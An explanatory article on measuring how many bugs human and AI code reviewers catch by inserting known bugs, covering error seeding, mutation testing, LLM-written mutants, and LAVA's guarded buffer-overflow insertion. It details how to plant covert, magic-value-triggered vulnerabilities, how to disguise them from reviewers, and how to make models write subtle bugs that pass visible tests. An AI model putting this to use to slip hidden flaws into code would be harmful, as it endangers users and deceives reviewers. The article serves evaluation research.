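# Inserting Known Bugs to Measure What Code Reviewers Catch

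## What is a code reviewer's recall, and why insert bugs to measure it?

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before the change goes into use. On most projects the author opens a pull request, a page that shows the lines added and removed, and a reviewer, who may be a colleague or an AI system, leaves comments on it. Reviewers comment on naming, style and design as well as correctness. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a finding by Czerwonka and colleagues that only 15% of review comments inside Microsoft pointed to a possible defect. Catching bugs is still a main reason for code review, and a reviewer's success at catching them is usually measured by recall, the share of the bugs in the code that the reviewer reports.

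Recall is hard to measure because somebody has to know which bugs were present. One way to know is to insert them. An inserted bug is a flaw that someone adds on purpose, recording where it is and what it does, whereas a natural bug is one that a person or a model made by mistake. Researchers have inserted bugs to test programmers, test suites and bug-finding tools since the early 1970s, and to test AI reviewers in the last few years.

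### The missing denominator

A code reviewer's recall is the fraction of the bugs in the code that the reviewer catches. A finished review lists only the problems the reviewer noticed. Checking each entry and counting the real bugs gives the numerator of recall, but the review doesn't show how many bugs the reviewer missed. A review that correctly reports three bugs looks the same whether the code had three bugs or thirty.

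The figures that AI companies publish about their own code reviewers often don't show how many bugs the reviewers miss. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company's reviewer finds issues in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, 7.5 on average, and that its engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. It gives no figure for missed bugs. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that authors change their code after 52.7% of the comments that OpenAI's reviewer leaves. These figures cover only the comments that the reviewers made.

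Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, measured both how useful AI reviewers' comments were and how many known bugs the reviewers missed. They collected 174 pull requests from open-source Python projects, choosing ones that had introduced a bug that developers later fixed, and had language models judge every comment the reviewers made. The judges rated 78.0% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, as useful, but the tool found the known bug in 8.1% of the pull requests. The strongest systems found it in about a third. The 8.1% counts only one known bug per pull request, and some of the useful comments may have described real bugs that nobody had recorded. Even so, a team that judged the tool only by its comments would not have known that it missed about eleven in twelve of the known bugs.

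People miss bugs too. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* also covers work by Kononenko and colleagues, who found that in 54% of code reviews in the Mozilla project, reviewers let through changes that contained bugs. Someone had to find those bugs afterwards to calculate that number, because the reviews alone don't show what reviewers missed.

### One function, two reviews

The terms are easiest to fix on a small example. This Python function should add up the last *n* prices in a list.

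```python
def total_of_last(prices, n):
    """Add up the last n prices."""
    total = 0
    for i in range(len(prices) - n, len(prices) - 1):
        total += prices[i]
    return total
```

Python's `range` leaves out its upper end, so the loop stops one item early and never adds the newest price. Programmers call this an off-by-one error. For the prices 3, 5 and 7 and *n* = 2, the function returns 5 instead of 12.

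Reviewer A leaves two comments: that the loop ends one item early, and that `total` keeps its value between calls, so results will creep upwards. The second comment is a false alarm, a report of a problem that does not exist, because the function sets `total` to zero on every call. Reviewer B leaves one comment, correctly pointing out that when *n* is larger than the length of the list, the index goes negative, so Python reads from the end of the list and can count some prices twice. Reviewer B does not mention the off-by-one error.

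Suppose someone inserted the off-by-one error and recorded it. This record of the code's known flaws is the ground truth, and a scorer compares each review with it. Reviewer A reported the one recorded bug, so its recall is 1 out of 1, while Reviewer B's is 0 out of 1. Precision is the share of a reviewer's reports that are real problems. Reviewer A's is 1 out of 2. Reviewer B's depends on how the scorer treats a comment that matches nothing in the record. A strict scorer counts it as a false alarm, although it is correct. If someone then adds the negative index to the ground truth, the same reviews get different scores.

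| | Record holds the off-by-one error only | Record holds both bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A, recall | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Reviewer A, precision | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Reviewer B, recall | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Reviewer B, precision (strict scorer) | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

There also has to be a way to establish that the code is wrong. Testers call this the oracle, and it can be a failing test, a crash or a proof. For the off-by-one error, a test that feeds in 3, 5 and 7 with *n* = 2 and expects 12 is enough. The oracle for Reviewer B's comment is less obvious, because the function's one-line description doesn't specify what "the last five" of three prices should mean, and someone may have to ask whoever wrote it. An oracle can also miss a bug. If the test uses the prices 3, 5 and 0 with the same *n*, the correct result is 5 and the faulty function also returns 5, so the test passes despite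 the bug.

Recall on its own is also easy to inflate. A reviewer who flags every line will catch most of the bugs but raise many false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues chose to accept somewhat lower recall from OpenAI's reviewer in return for fewer false alarms, reasoning that developers bypass a noisy tool. A recall figure should therefore be reported with precision, or at least with a count of false alarms.

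### When models write and check the code

Models now write much of the code that goes through review, and the reviewer is often a model too. In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by the review vendor CodeRabbit, 47% said that their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). Developers also use judgments about code to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a model towards the answers that human raters score highly, so a rater who misses a bug rewards the model for writing it. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*) trained language models to write reviews pointing out flaws in an answer, and these critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless. Automatic tests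 can also reward bugs. A test suite that accepts a wrong program accepts it on every attempt, as Zhang (2026) notes in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, and roughly half of the programs that his suite wrongly rewarded contained genuine bugs. He saw no meaningful loss of ability on held-out tasks, but the models were small and training lasted only 400 steps. Gupta and Joshi (2026, *Checking the Checkers*) concluded from 58 studies that the kind of checking error matters more than its frequency, because random errors mostly slow learning down, while errors that the model can learn to trigger may stall it or make it collapse. If that carries over to reviewers, one who always misses the same sort of bug does more harm to training than one who misses more bugs at random.

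### Where known flaws come from

The obvious source of known flaws is natural bugs that were discovered later. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected bugs that developers had confirmed and fixed, traced each one to the pull request that introduced it, and rolled the repository back to that point. An AI reviewer then reviews the original change without being told that it contains a bug. The main advantage of these bugs is that they are not artificial, but finding them takes a lot of filtering. The team started from 304,601 pull requests with review threads and 195,075 that looked like bug fixes, and ended up with 1,000 open-source review tasks after sampling and several rounds of filtering. The researchers checked 40 of the bugs by hand and judged 37 to be concrete defects that a reviewer could have detected.

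The harder problem is that this sample contains only bugs that somebody has found, a limit that Trębacz and colleagues acknowledged in their own recall test. How a bug was found also seems to matter. The best reviewer that Yang and colleagues tested caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had spotted before the change was merged, and 64.2% of those that people found only afterwards, counting its top five comments in each case. If the code is public, a model may also have read the repository, including the fix, during training. On a company's private code, which the models could not have seen, performance dropped by up to 25.5%. Yang and colleagues attributed part of that drop to the private bugs requiring more knowledge of the project, so it doesn't measure memorisation alone.

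Records of natural bugs can also be wrong. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reviews data on vulnerabilities, the bugs that an attacker can exploit. Dataset builders commonly find these by looking at security fixes, and may label every function that a fix touched as vulnerable, including functions that had nothing wrong with them. In widely used collections, fewer than 60% of the labels are accurate. A working exploit is far better evidence but takes far more effort to obtain. The builders of one benchmark went through 448 catalogued vulnerabilities and kept only 23 cases with working exploits.

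Developers can also put an old bug back by undoing its fix in the current version of the program. The inserted bug is then one that first arose naturally, and if the original fix came with a test, that test can serve as the oracle. This works only while the surrounding code still resembles the code that the fix changed, and it is also limited to bugs that somebody once found.

Making bugs by rule avoids relying on historical ones. For example, a program could produce the off-by-one error in `total_of_last` by applying the rule "subtract one from the upper end of a loop". A copy of a program with one small change like this is called a mutant, and a machine can generate thousands of them. *Large-Scale Automated Vulnerability Addition and the Search for Truth* (Leek, 2016) described LAVA, a more elaborate system that had inserted thousands of bugs into programs of up to two million lines. Each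 bug comes with an input that triggers it, which shows that the bug is real. Leek was also addressing the missing denominator, since without ground truth, neither the makers nor the users of bug-finding tools could measure how often the tools miss bugs or raise false alarms. Artificial bugs can be less realistic, however. Nong and colleagues note that artificial vulnerabilities in older test collections proved easier to detect than real ones, and that the ranking of detectors reversed between one collection and another. Some rule-made changes also leave the program's behaviour unchanged, so there is no bug for a reviewer to catch.

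People can write the bugs by hand. For *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), the researcher prepared 30 pull requests to copies of ten open-source projects, inserted defects in 25 and left 5 correct. Before opening each pull request, the researcher wrote a separate scoring rule for each defect and checked that the rule matched the changed code but not the original. The method works equally well with human reviewers. For *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), researchers inserted faults into Python files and tracked reviewers' eyes as they read. Writing bugs by hand is slow and depends on the writer's imagination. According to *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), people who insert errors tend to choose faults that are simple to define and manage, and may not think of some kinds that occur naturally. To counter this, OpenAI asked its contractors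 to check that an AI critic sometimes missed the bugs they wrote. Language models can write bugs much faster than contractors can, but someone then has to confirm that each one is a bug and looks like a mistake a programmer would make.

Inserting bugs gives an experimenter more control than any archive of natural bugs. The experimenter can put the same mistake in an easy place and a hard one, count false alarms on a correct copy, and use private code that no model has read. However, the record is complete only for the inserted bugs. The code may also contain natural bugs that nobody knows about, and a reviewer who reports one ends up in the same position as Reviewer B.

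### Bebugging and error seeding

The idea of inserting known bugs came from radar. Operators who watch a screen for hours, waiting for something that almost never happens, stop paying attention, so the designers of surveillance systems added artificial aircraft to keep them alert. The system could also score the operators, since it knew which aircraft were artificial. In *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (1971), Gerald Weinberg proposed doing the same to programmers, which he called "bebugging". A system would insert random errors into a program and keep their locations secret. The rate at which the programmer found them would estimate the rate at which he was finding the errors nobody knew about. Weinberg mainly wanted to train programmers and cure them of overconfidence. He admitted that a program bug is harder to fake well than an aircraft on a screen.

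In 1972, Harlan Mills of IBM used the method to measure the program instead of the programmer. In his version, known as error seeding, testers search code that holds both inserted and original errors, and the share of inserted errors they find is used to estimate how many original ones there are. According to an early guide to software testing from NIST, the US standards agency, this assumes that the inserted errors have the same statistical properties as the original ones. To come closer to meeting that assumption, the guide suggests Tausworthe's proposal to pick lines at random and alter them in various ways. The inventors of mutation testing were doing much the same at about that time, for a different purpose.

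## How does mutation testing create bugs, and can mutants test a reviewer?

Mutation testing evaluates a program's test suite. A tool makes many mutants, which are copies of the program with one small change each, and runs the suite on every one. If no test fails on a mutant, the suite may have a gap. The tool also records where each change is, so the same mutants could be used to measure a reviewer's recall. However, the method's inventors designed it for test suites, which find bugs by running code, while reviewers mainly read it.

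### From operators to a mutation score

A mutation testing tool changes code by fixed rules called mutation operators. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) lists the five that Google uses. Google's tool can replace an arithmetic operator (`a + b` becomes `a - b`), a logical connector (`a && b` becomes `a || b`) or a comparison (`a > b` becomes `a >= b` or `true`). It can also insert a unary operator (`b` becomes `!b`) or delete a statement. Other tools also replace constants.

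This function is correct:

```python
def capped(price, cap):
    """Return the price, but never more than the cap."""
    if price > cap:
        return cap
    return price
```

Suppose its test suite has a single test, which checks that `capped(12, 10)` returns 10. Four possible mutants behave like this:

| Mutant | Change | `capped(12, 10)`, should be 10 | `capped(7, 10)`, should be 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
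| A | `price > cap` becomes `price < cap` | 12 | 10 |
| B | the whole `if` block disappears | 12 | 7 |
| C | `price > cap` becomes `True` | 10 | 10 |
| D | `price > cap` becomes `price >= cap` | 10 | 7 |

The test fails on mutants A and B, which testers call "killing" them. C and D survive. C returns the cap for every price, and the suite has no test that catches this. A second test that expects 7 from `capped(7, 10)` would kill it. No test can kill D, because it differs from the original only when the price equals the cap, and then both versions return the same number. D is called an equivalent mutant and contains no bug.

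The mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the number of mutants that are not equivalent. With one test the score is 2 out of 3, and with both tests it is 3 out of 3. If nobody notices that D is equivalent, the scores become 2 out of 4 and 3 out of 4, and a tester may waste time trying to write a test that kills D when no test can.

People have to pick out equivalent mutants, which behave identically to the original program, by hand because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave identically, as Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) point out in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* Estimates of the share of mutants that are equivalent range from 5% to 20%, according to Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*.

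### The competent programmer and the coupling effect

Many natural bugs look nothing like a flipped comparison, so it isn't obvious that a test suite that kills mutants will also catch natural bugs. Two hypotheses are supposed to explain why it would.

The competent programmer hypothesis is that a competent programmer who understands the task writes a program that is either correct or "close" to correct. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues assume this in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*. If the hypothesis holds, small changes to a correct program would resemble the mistakes that such a programmer makes.

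The other is the coupling effect, which DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) described in *Hints on Test Data Selection*. They observed that tests that uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too. For example, a test with a price of exactly zero can expose both a flipped comparison at zero and a long pricing algorithm that mishandles zero. If the effect holds generally, a suite that kills simple mutants will also catch bugs that no mutation operator could have made.

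Early checks of these ideas against natural bugs disagreed. Two teams studied the same 38 natural bugs in the same C program. Andrews and colleagues found that test suites detected mutants and natural bugs at practically the same rate, while Namin and Kakarla found only a weak correlation. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) reviewed that dispute in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* and ran a much larger study. They started with 1,179 apparent bug fixes from five open-source Java programs totaling 321,000 lines. They dropped every bug that no test could reproduce or that they could not separate from unrelated edits, which left 357 natural bugs.

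For each bug, the researchers had two versions of the developers' test suite, one that missed the bug and one that caught it, which differed only in one new or modified test. They then made about 230,000 mutants of the fixed programs and checked whether the test that caught the bug also killed additional mutants. It did for 73% of the bugs, which the researchers called coupled to mutants. When the test ran only lines that the suite already ran, it killed only two additional mutants on average, and 40% of such tests killed none.

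Just and colleagues inspected the remaining 95 bugs by hand. They judged that better operators could have represented 32 of them, such as one that swaps two arguments of the same type. For the other 63, or 17% of all the bugs, they saw no suitable operator. In 37 of these the programmer had used a wrong or oversimplified algorithm, and in 7 the fix was to delete code. In one bug the programmer had called `getPct`, which returns a percentage, instead of `getCumPct`, which returns a cumulative percentage. A tool could make that swap, but it would have to try every method name in the program to find it. The competent programmer hypothesis seems weakest for the algorithm bugs, because a programmer who picks the wrong algorithm can be many edits away from a correct program.

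The team also generated 35,141 test suites automatically and found that suites with higher mutation scores tended to catch more natural bugs. The correlation was usually moderate or strong, and in four of the five programs it was significantly stronger than the correlation between bugs caught and statement coverage, the share of statements that a suite runs.

Papadakis and colleagues objected that larger test suites kill more mutants and catch more bugs simply because they contain more tests. They took 231 of the same Java bugs and 68 natural bugs in C programs, and drew 10,000 random test suites for each bug. When the suites varied in size, most correlations between mutation score and bug detection ranged from 0.35 to 0.75. Among suites of equal size, they fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20.

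The mutation score was still somewhat useful despite the weak correlations. Among suites of equal size, the tenth with the highest mutation scores beat randomly chosen ones by an average of 11 percentage points for the Java bugs and 46 for the C bugs, although the researchers found no significant improvement for 93 of the Java bugs. They attribute these mixed results to how few mutants matter. For half of the bugs, at least one mutant failed almost the same tests as the bug did, but only about 1% of all mutants came even moderately close, and the rest added noise to the score.

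In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), four of whom had worked on the 2014 study, replied that suite size is not a confounding variable and that experimenters should not fix it. They argued that developers enlarge a suite by adding tests that meet goals, so size and mutation score grow together, and large suites with low scores are rare in practice. Drawing equal-sized suites at random therefore produces comparisons that no developer faces. The argument is persuasive for a developer deciding which test to write next. A researcher who wants to know whether mutants behave like natural bugs has more reason to care about the drop, because a score that mostly reflects the number of tests would be weak evidence about the mutants.

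Mutants can also rank bug-finding techniques differently than natural bugs do. In *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants*, Luo, Moran and colleagues (2018) tested eight techniques for reordering a test suite to find bugs sooner. On average, mutants overstated the techniques' performance on natural bugs by about 20%. After the researchers removed trivial and redundant mutants, the remaining ones understated it by about 3%. Even so, the technique that did best on mutants did not necessarily do best on natural bugs.

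### What changes when the detector is a reader

A mutant used to test a reviewer has to be in lines that the pull request adds or changes. A test suite can catch a mutant anywhere in the code it runs, but a reviewer sees the changed lines and a little of the code around them. A mutant in another file would count as a miss even though the reviewer had no reason to open that file.

Equivalent mutants also do more harm when testing reviewers than when comparing test suites. Just and colleagues left them in their data, which was reasonable because every suite in a comparison faced the same ones. But a reviewer who correctly says nothing about mutant D in the table above is scored as missing a bug, and one who wrongly complains about it is scored as catching one. If 20 of 100 mutants are equivalent, a perfect reviewer scores 80%, and one who finds half of the true bugs scores 40%.

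Some mutants are too easy to spot. Few programmers would leave `if True:` in finished code, so a reviewer can object to mutant C without working out what the function does. Mutant A can return more than the cap, which contradicts the function's description. But a single changed character in a long pull request is easy to skim past. Only a comparison using the same reviewers can show whether mutants are easier or harder to catch than natural bugs overall.

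The coupling effect has no obvious counterpart in code reading. It arises in testing because one input can make several different bugs produce a wrong result through the same path. A reader who notices flipped comparisons may still miss a wrong algorithm, because recognising it requires knowing the right one. High recall on mutants is therefore weak evidence of high recall on the 17% of Just and colleagues' bugs that no mutation operator could represent.

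The dispute over suite size does apply to reviewers, with the number of comments in place of the number of tests. A reviewer who leaves forty comments will probably catch more mutants and more natural bugs than one who leaves four. If recall on mutants predicted recall on natural bugs, researchers would need to check that the number of comments alone didn't explain the correlation.

With those differences in mind, an experimenter could turn a merged pull request into a review task as follows.

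1. Choose a pull request whose changed lines have good tests. Private or very recent code is better, since an AI reviewer is unlikely to have seen it in training.
2. Apply one operator to one added or changed line, avoiding lines such as log messages, where a change hardly matters.
3. Run the tests, and keep the mutant only if at least one test passes on the original and fails on the mutant. That test is the oracle.
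4. Remove the failing tests from the version that the reviewer will see. Otherwise an AI reviewer that can run code could find the bug by running them.
5. Build the pull request again so that the mutated line looks like part of the author's change. A separate commit that alters one character would give the bug away.
6. Record the file, the line, the wrong behaviour and an input that triggers it. This is the ground truth.
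7. Give the original pull request to other reviewers, or to the same AI system in a fresh session, and count the false alarms.

On projects that run their tests before review, most of the bugs that reach a reviewer have already passed those tests, so surviving mutants seem more realistic than killed ones. But equivalent mutants, which contain no bug, always survive. If a tool makes 100 mutants, 10 of them equivalent, and the tests kill 70, a third of the survivors contain no bug. Steps 3 and 4 deal with this by using a test to prove that the mutant is a bug and then hiding the test, which gives the reviewer a real bug that the remaining tests miss.

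### Surviving mutants in code review at Google and Facebook

Google shows mutants to code reviewers every day, but it does so to improve tests rather than to measure the reviewers. When a developer sends a change for review, the company's tool makes mutants in the changed lines that at least one test runs, at most one per line. It runs the tests and shows some of the surviving mutants next to the code, to both the author and the reviewers. A reviewer can click "Please fix" to ask for a test that kills the mutant, and anyone who finds the mutant pointless can click "Not useful".

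At first, developers rated 85% of the mutants unproductive. A typical one changed the initial capacity of a Java list from 64 to 16, which a test could detect, but such a test wouldn't be worth writing. Engineers turned years of this feedback into rules for which code not to mutate, and Petrović and colleagues report that the share of productive mutants rose to 89%. Their evaluation covered almost 17 million mutants, and developers saw 2 million of them.

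This practice evaluates tests, not reviewers. The tool labels each mutant as a mutant, the code under review doesn't contain it, and the reviewer only has to decide whether a test is missing, so the results don't show what the reviewer would have caught unaided. Google's filters are still useful for designing a reviewer test, because it makes little sense to penalise a reviewer for missing an inserted bug that developers would call pointless.

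Showing mutants to developers seems to improve testing. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) compared files in which developers had seen mutants with files in which they had seen only coverage reports. The more often mutants had appeared in a file, the more test code developers changed along with it (a rank correlation of 0.9), while coverage reports showed a weak negative relationship. Google did not assign projects at random, but the researchers checked several other explanations and rejected them. They also found evidence from past high-priority bugs that running the tool on the change that introduced the bug would have shown a surviving mutant that the tests written for the fix later killed.

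Facebook's tool, Mutation Monkey, came closer to sending inserted bugs through review. *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (Beller, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes how the tool's operators were learned from natural bugs by reversing past fixes. The most common pattern among fixes for crashes was an added null check, so the corresponding operator removes one. The tool then submitted each mutant to the code review system as a separate change, which triggered the same automatic checks as a developer's change. Developers saw only the mutants that the tests failed to catch, again as evidence about the tests.

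Over two months the tool made more than 15,000 mutants, and 60–70% survived testing, compared with about 15% for Google's general-purpose operators. Beller and colleagues credit the tool's more realistic operators, though differences between the two companies' code and tests may explain some of the gap. Of the 26 developers they interviewed, 24 agreed that the mutant revealed a lack of testing, and almost half said they would act on it.

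### Mutants written by language models

Language models can write bugs for many purposes, including training other models to repair code. In mutation testing, the hope is that a model will produce mutants closer to natural bugs than fixed rules can. Researchers measure that closeness by comparing which tests fail, and Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, describe three measures:

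- Real-bug detection asks whether the tests that reveal a natural bug also detect the mutants made for it.
- The coupling rate is the proportion of the generated mutants that are coupled to natural bugs.
- The Ochiai coefficient compares the set of tests that fail on the mutant with the set that fail on the natural bug. It is the number of tests in both sets, divided by the square root of the product of the two sets' sizes.

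If a natural bug makes 4 tests fail, a mutant makes 9 fail, and 3 tests fail for both, the Ochiai coefficient is 3 divided by the square root of 4 × 9, or 0.5. A coefficient of 1 means that the bug and the mutant make exactly the same tests fail.

Wang and colleagues built SMART, a system that divides a Java function into chunks and searches 130,000 natural bugs for one in similar code. It then shows that bug and its fix to a language model as an example. The researchers also trained models on 13,760 mutants that were coupled to natural bugs in projects outside their evaluation. In one case SMART retrieved a bug that confused columns with rows, and the model changed `getRowCount` to `getColumnCount` in the new code. None of Google's five operators would make that change, and a reader could easily take it for a programmer's mistake.

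On 1,991 natural Java bugs, SMART's real-bug detection was 92.6%, compared with 57.9% for LLMut and 32.0% for LLMorpheus, two earlier tools that also use language models. The average Ochiai coefficient was 0.38 for SMART, 0.26 for LLMut and about 0.10 for LLMorpheus. This is a large improvement, but at 0.38 a typical mutant still fails a rather different set of tests from the natural bug.

For testing reviewers, the average and the coupling rate are more useful than real-bug detection. A test suite runs against all the mutants, so one good mutant among many can be enough, but a reviewer usually gets one bug per pull request, and a mutant picked at random will probably be a poor imitation of a real bug. This is also true of rule-made mutants. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* compared 32,002 of them with 144 natural bugs, using a scale based on how many tests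 failed and why, and found that 9.92% were strongly coupled. An experimenter who has natural bugs to compare against can choose the closest mutants, but could also give reviewers the natural bugs instead.

Wang and colleagues leave equivalent mutants in their counts because they consider them negligible in number. Kiele and colleagues used two sets of tests to screen them out. They gave five language models a programming exercise, its correct solution and a small set of visible tests, and asked for a subtle bug that would pass those tests. A mutant counted as a verified bug only if it passed every visible test and failed at least one test in a far larger hidden set, which rules out equivalent mutants as long as the hidden tests are correct. The method also avoids the trade-off between realism and proof, because the bug gets past the visible tests and the hidden tests still provide an oracle.

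When the prompt included the tests, the models produced verified bugs in 87.7% of attempts on one set of exercises and 79.1% on another. Without the tests, the rates fell to 12.2% and 23.0%, and the rates for mutmut, a rule-based tool for Python, were 4.4% and 5.7%. These figures measure how well each method gets past particular tests. The verified bugs were about as subtle under all three methods, judging by the share of hidden tests that each bug failed. Seeing the tests therefore made the models much better at finding gaps in them, but didn't make the bugs harder to trigger. The exercises are also small, self-contained functions with a written problem statement, so a reviewer would have far less to read than in an ordinary pull request.

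## How are security vulnerabilities inserted into real programs?

Most security vulnerabilities stay hidden until somebody gives the program a hostile input. This makes them harder to insert than mutants. A failing test confirms that a mutant is a bug, but an inserted vulnerability should leave the tests passing, so whoever inserts it needs a hostile input to prove that the flaw is real. Researchers built the earlier insertion systems to evaluate bug-finding software, especially fuzzers, which run a program on many generated inputs and look for crashes. Newer systems use language models to write the flaws, mainly as training data for other models.

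### What LAVA's designers wanted from a bug

In 2016 Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues presented *LAVA*, which they believed to be the first fully automated system for inserting bugs into real programs. Collecting natural bugs was slow, and another team had needed about six months to assemble 14 well-documented ones with inputs that triggered them. Larger collections existed, but they consisted of tiny artificial programs. Any public collection also becomes less useful once toolmakers tune their tools to it.

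The researchers listed five requirements. The bugs in a test collection should:

- be cheap and plentiful, so that people can throw away a used set and make a new one;
- occur at all stages of a program's run;
- sit among control flow and data flow typical of real programs;
- each come with an input that triggers the bug, which proves that it exists;
- show up on only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, since otherwise anyone who ran the program would notice.

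Simple rules like those used in mutation testing don't meet these requirements. When the researchers replaced a safer string-copying function with a less safe one throughout bash, the Linux command shell, the program crashed on startup. Even when a rule leaves the program running, nobody knows which input, if any, will reach the altered line and do damage.

LAVA inserts buffer overflows into C programs. A buffer overflow is a read or write outside the block of memory set aside for some data. For each overflow it inserts, LAVA finds input bytes that the program barely uses and makes the overflow depend on them.

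### Finding bytes that the program ignores

LAVA finds those bytes by running the program on an ordinary input file under taint analysis, which labels every byte of the input and tracks which values in the program depend on each byte. LAVA computes two numbers from the labels. The taint compute number counts how many layers of calculation separate a value from the input, so a direct copy of input bytes scores 0. Liveness counts how many of the program's branches an input byte has helped decide.

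If both numbers are low, LAVA calls the value a DUA ("dead, uncomplicated and available" data). It is dead because the input bytes it comes from hardly affect which path the program takes, uncomplicated because it is nearly a plain copy of those bytes, and available because the program holds it in a variable at that point. An attacker can set such a value to anything and the program will run as before.

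Real file formats contain many bytes like this. The Linux utility `file` identifies a program without using the header bytes that give the starting position of a certain table, so those bytes are dead. However, `file` did use several bytes that the format's specification marks as unused, which is a good reason to observe the program instead of trusting the documentation.

LAVA also needs an attack point, a place later in the run where the DUA could cause an overflow if the program used it there. In the first version these were function calls with a pointer or an integer among their arguments. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues explain the method on a small function, shown here with comments added:

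```c
void foo(int a, int b, char *s, char *d, int n) {
    // a, b and n are copied straight from the input file
    int c = a + b;
    if (a != 0xdeadbeef)     // a decides a branch
        return;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)   // n decides when the loop ends
        c += s[i];
    // attack point: copy n + c bytes from s to d
    memcpy(d, s, n + c);
}
```

By the time the program reaches `memcpy`, LAVA has these measurements:

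| Variable | Input bytes | Taint compute number | Liveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a` | 0–3 | 0 | 1 |
| `b` | 4–7 | 0 | 0 |
| `n` | 8–11 | 0 | *n* |
| `c` | 0–7 | *n* + 1 | 1 for the bytes of `a`, 0 for those of `b` |

Only `b` qualifies. Changing `a` would make the function return early, changing `n` would alter the loop, and `c` is the result of too many additions to be set predictably. LAVA then rewrites the last line:

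```c
memcpy(d + (b == 0x6c617661) * b, s, n + c);
```

The comparison, which is the guard, equals 0 for almost every input, so the program adds nothing to `d` and copies to the usual place. If input bytes 4 to 7 hold the value 0x6c617661 ("lava" in ASCII), the comparison equals 1 and the program writes about 1.8 billion bytes past the start of the destination. A random four-byte value triggers the bug about once in 4.3 billion tries.

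The toy example also has a flaw that LAVA did not insert. Even before the edit, the number of bytes to copy depends on `b`, and the function never checks that number against the size of the destination. A reviewer who reported this would be right, but the report would match nothing in the ground truth, as with Reviewer B in the first section.

The DUA and the attack point are often in different functions, so LAVA adds code that saves the DUA in a global store and retrieves it at the attack point. In the program `file`, it saved the first four bytes of the input in one source file and used them in another, through helper functions called `lava_set` and `lava_get`. These names don't affect a fuzzer, but a human or AI reviewer would immediately find them suspicious, so an experimenter would have to disguise them and the magic number before using such a bug in a review.

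Finally, LAVA tests the bug by compiling the changed program, writing the magic value into the right bytes of the original input file, and running the program on that file. The bug counts only if the program stops with an error code that indicates a memory fault. The researchers also ran the changed programs on the unmodified inputs and never saw a crash.

### How many bugs LAVA made, and who found them

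The researchers tried LAVA on four programs with one input file each. It proposed far more bugs than they could compile and test, so they tested 2,000 random candidates per program:

| Program | Lines of C | Candidate bugs | Confirmed of 2,000 | Seconds per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `file` | 10,809 | 17,518 | 774 (38.7%) | 16 |
| `readelf` | 21,052 | 276,367 | 1,064 (53.2%) | 354 |
| `bash` | 98,871 | 447,645 | 192 (9.6%) | 153 |
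| `tshark` | 2,186,252 | 1,240,777 | 354 (17.7%) | 542 |

They estimated by extrapolation that almost 400,000 of the candidates were real. The two measures predicted success, with 51.9% of candidates working when both were below 10 and 11.9% working when liveness exceeded 1,000. A single input exercises only part of a program, which limited how widely the bugs were spread. The candidates in `readelf` involved only two source files.

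Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues then tested two well-known tools, a fuzzer and one that used symbolic execution. They left the tools unnamed because they considered the evaluation preliminary. Symbolic execution treats the input as unknown, collects the conditions that lead to each path through the program, and uses a solver to find an input that satisfies them.

Their first collection, LAVA-1, contained 69 bugs in `file`, each in its own copy of the program. For most of the bugs, any value within a certain range would set off the overflow, and the researchers varied the width of that range. In the "knob and trigger" bugs, two bytes had to match a magic value while two others set the size of the overflow. Each tool had five hours per bug. These counts follow from the percentages that the researchers reported:

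| Values that trigger the bug | Bugs | Found by fuzzer | Found by symbolic execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| 128 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 16,384 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| About 2.1 million | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| About 268 million | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Knob and trigger | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 69 | 23 (33%) | 6 (9%) |

The pattern fits how the tools work. A fuzzer that changes bytes at random will hit a four-byte trigger that accepts 268 million values about once in 16 tries, but it will almost never guess a single exact value. A solver finds an exact value as easily as any other, and that tool was limited by how deep into the program it could get. The fuzzer's recall on LAVA-1 therefore depends as much on the mix of trigger widths the researchers chose as on the fuzzer. It also depends on how the guard is written. If the program compared the four bytes one after another, a fuzzer that detects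 when it reaches new code could guess them separately, with at most 256 possibilities for each.

The second collection, LAVA-M, had many bugs in the same copy of each program, since both tools are designed to run for a long time on one target. It covered four small Linux utilities and 2,265 bugs, all with a single trigger value. After five hours per program, the fuzzer had found 16 bugs and the symbolic-execution tool 27. Together they had found 41, or 1.8%. Of the 2,265 bugs, 2,136 were in one program, `who`, where the fuzzer found nothing until the sixth hour. On the other three programs, the two tools together found 23 of 129 bugs, or 18%. Total recall can hide this difference because it depends mostly on the program with the most bugs.

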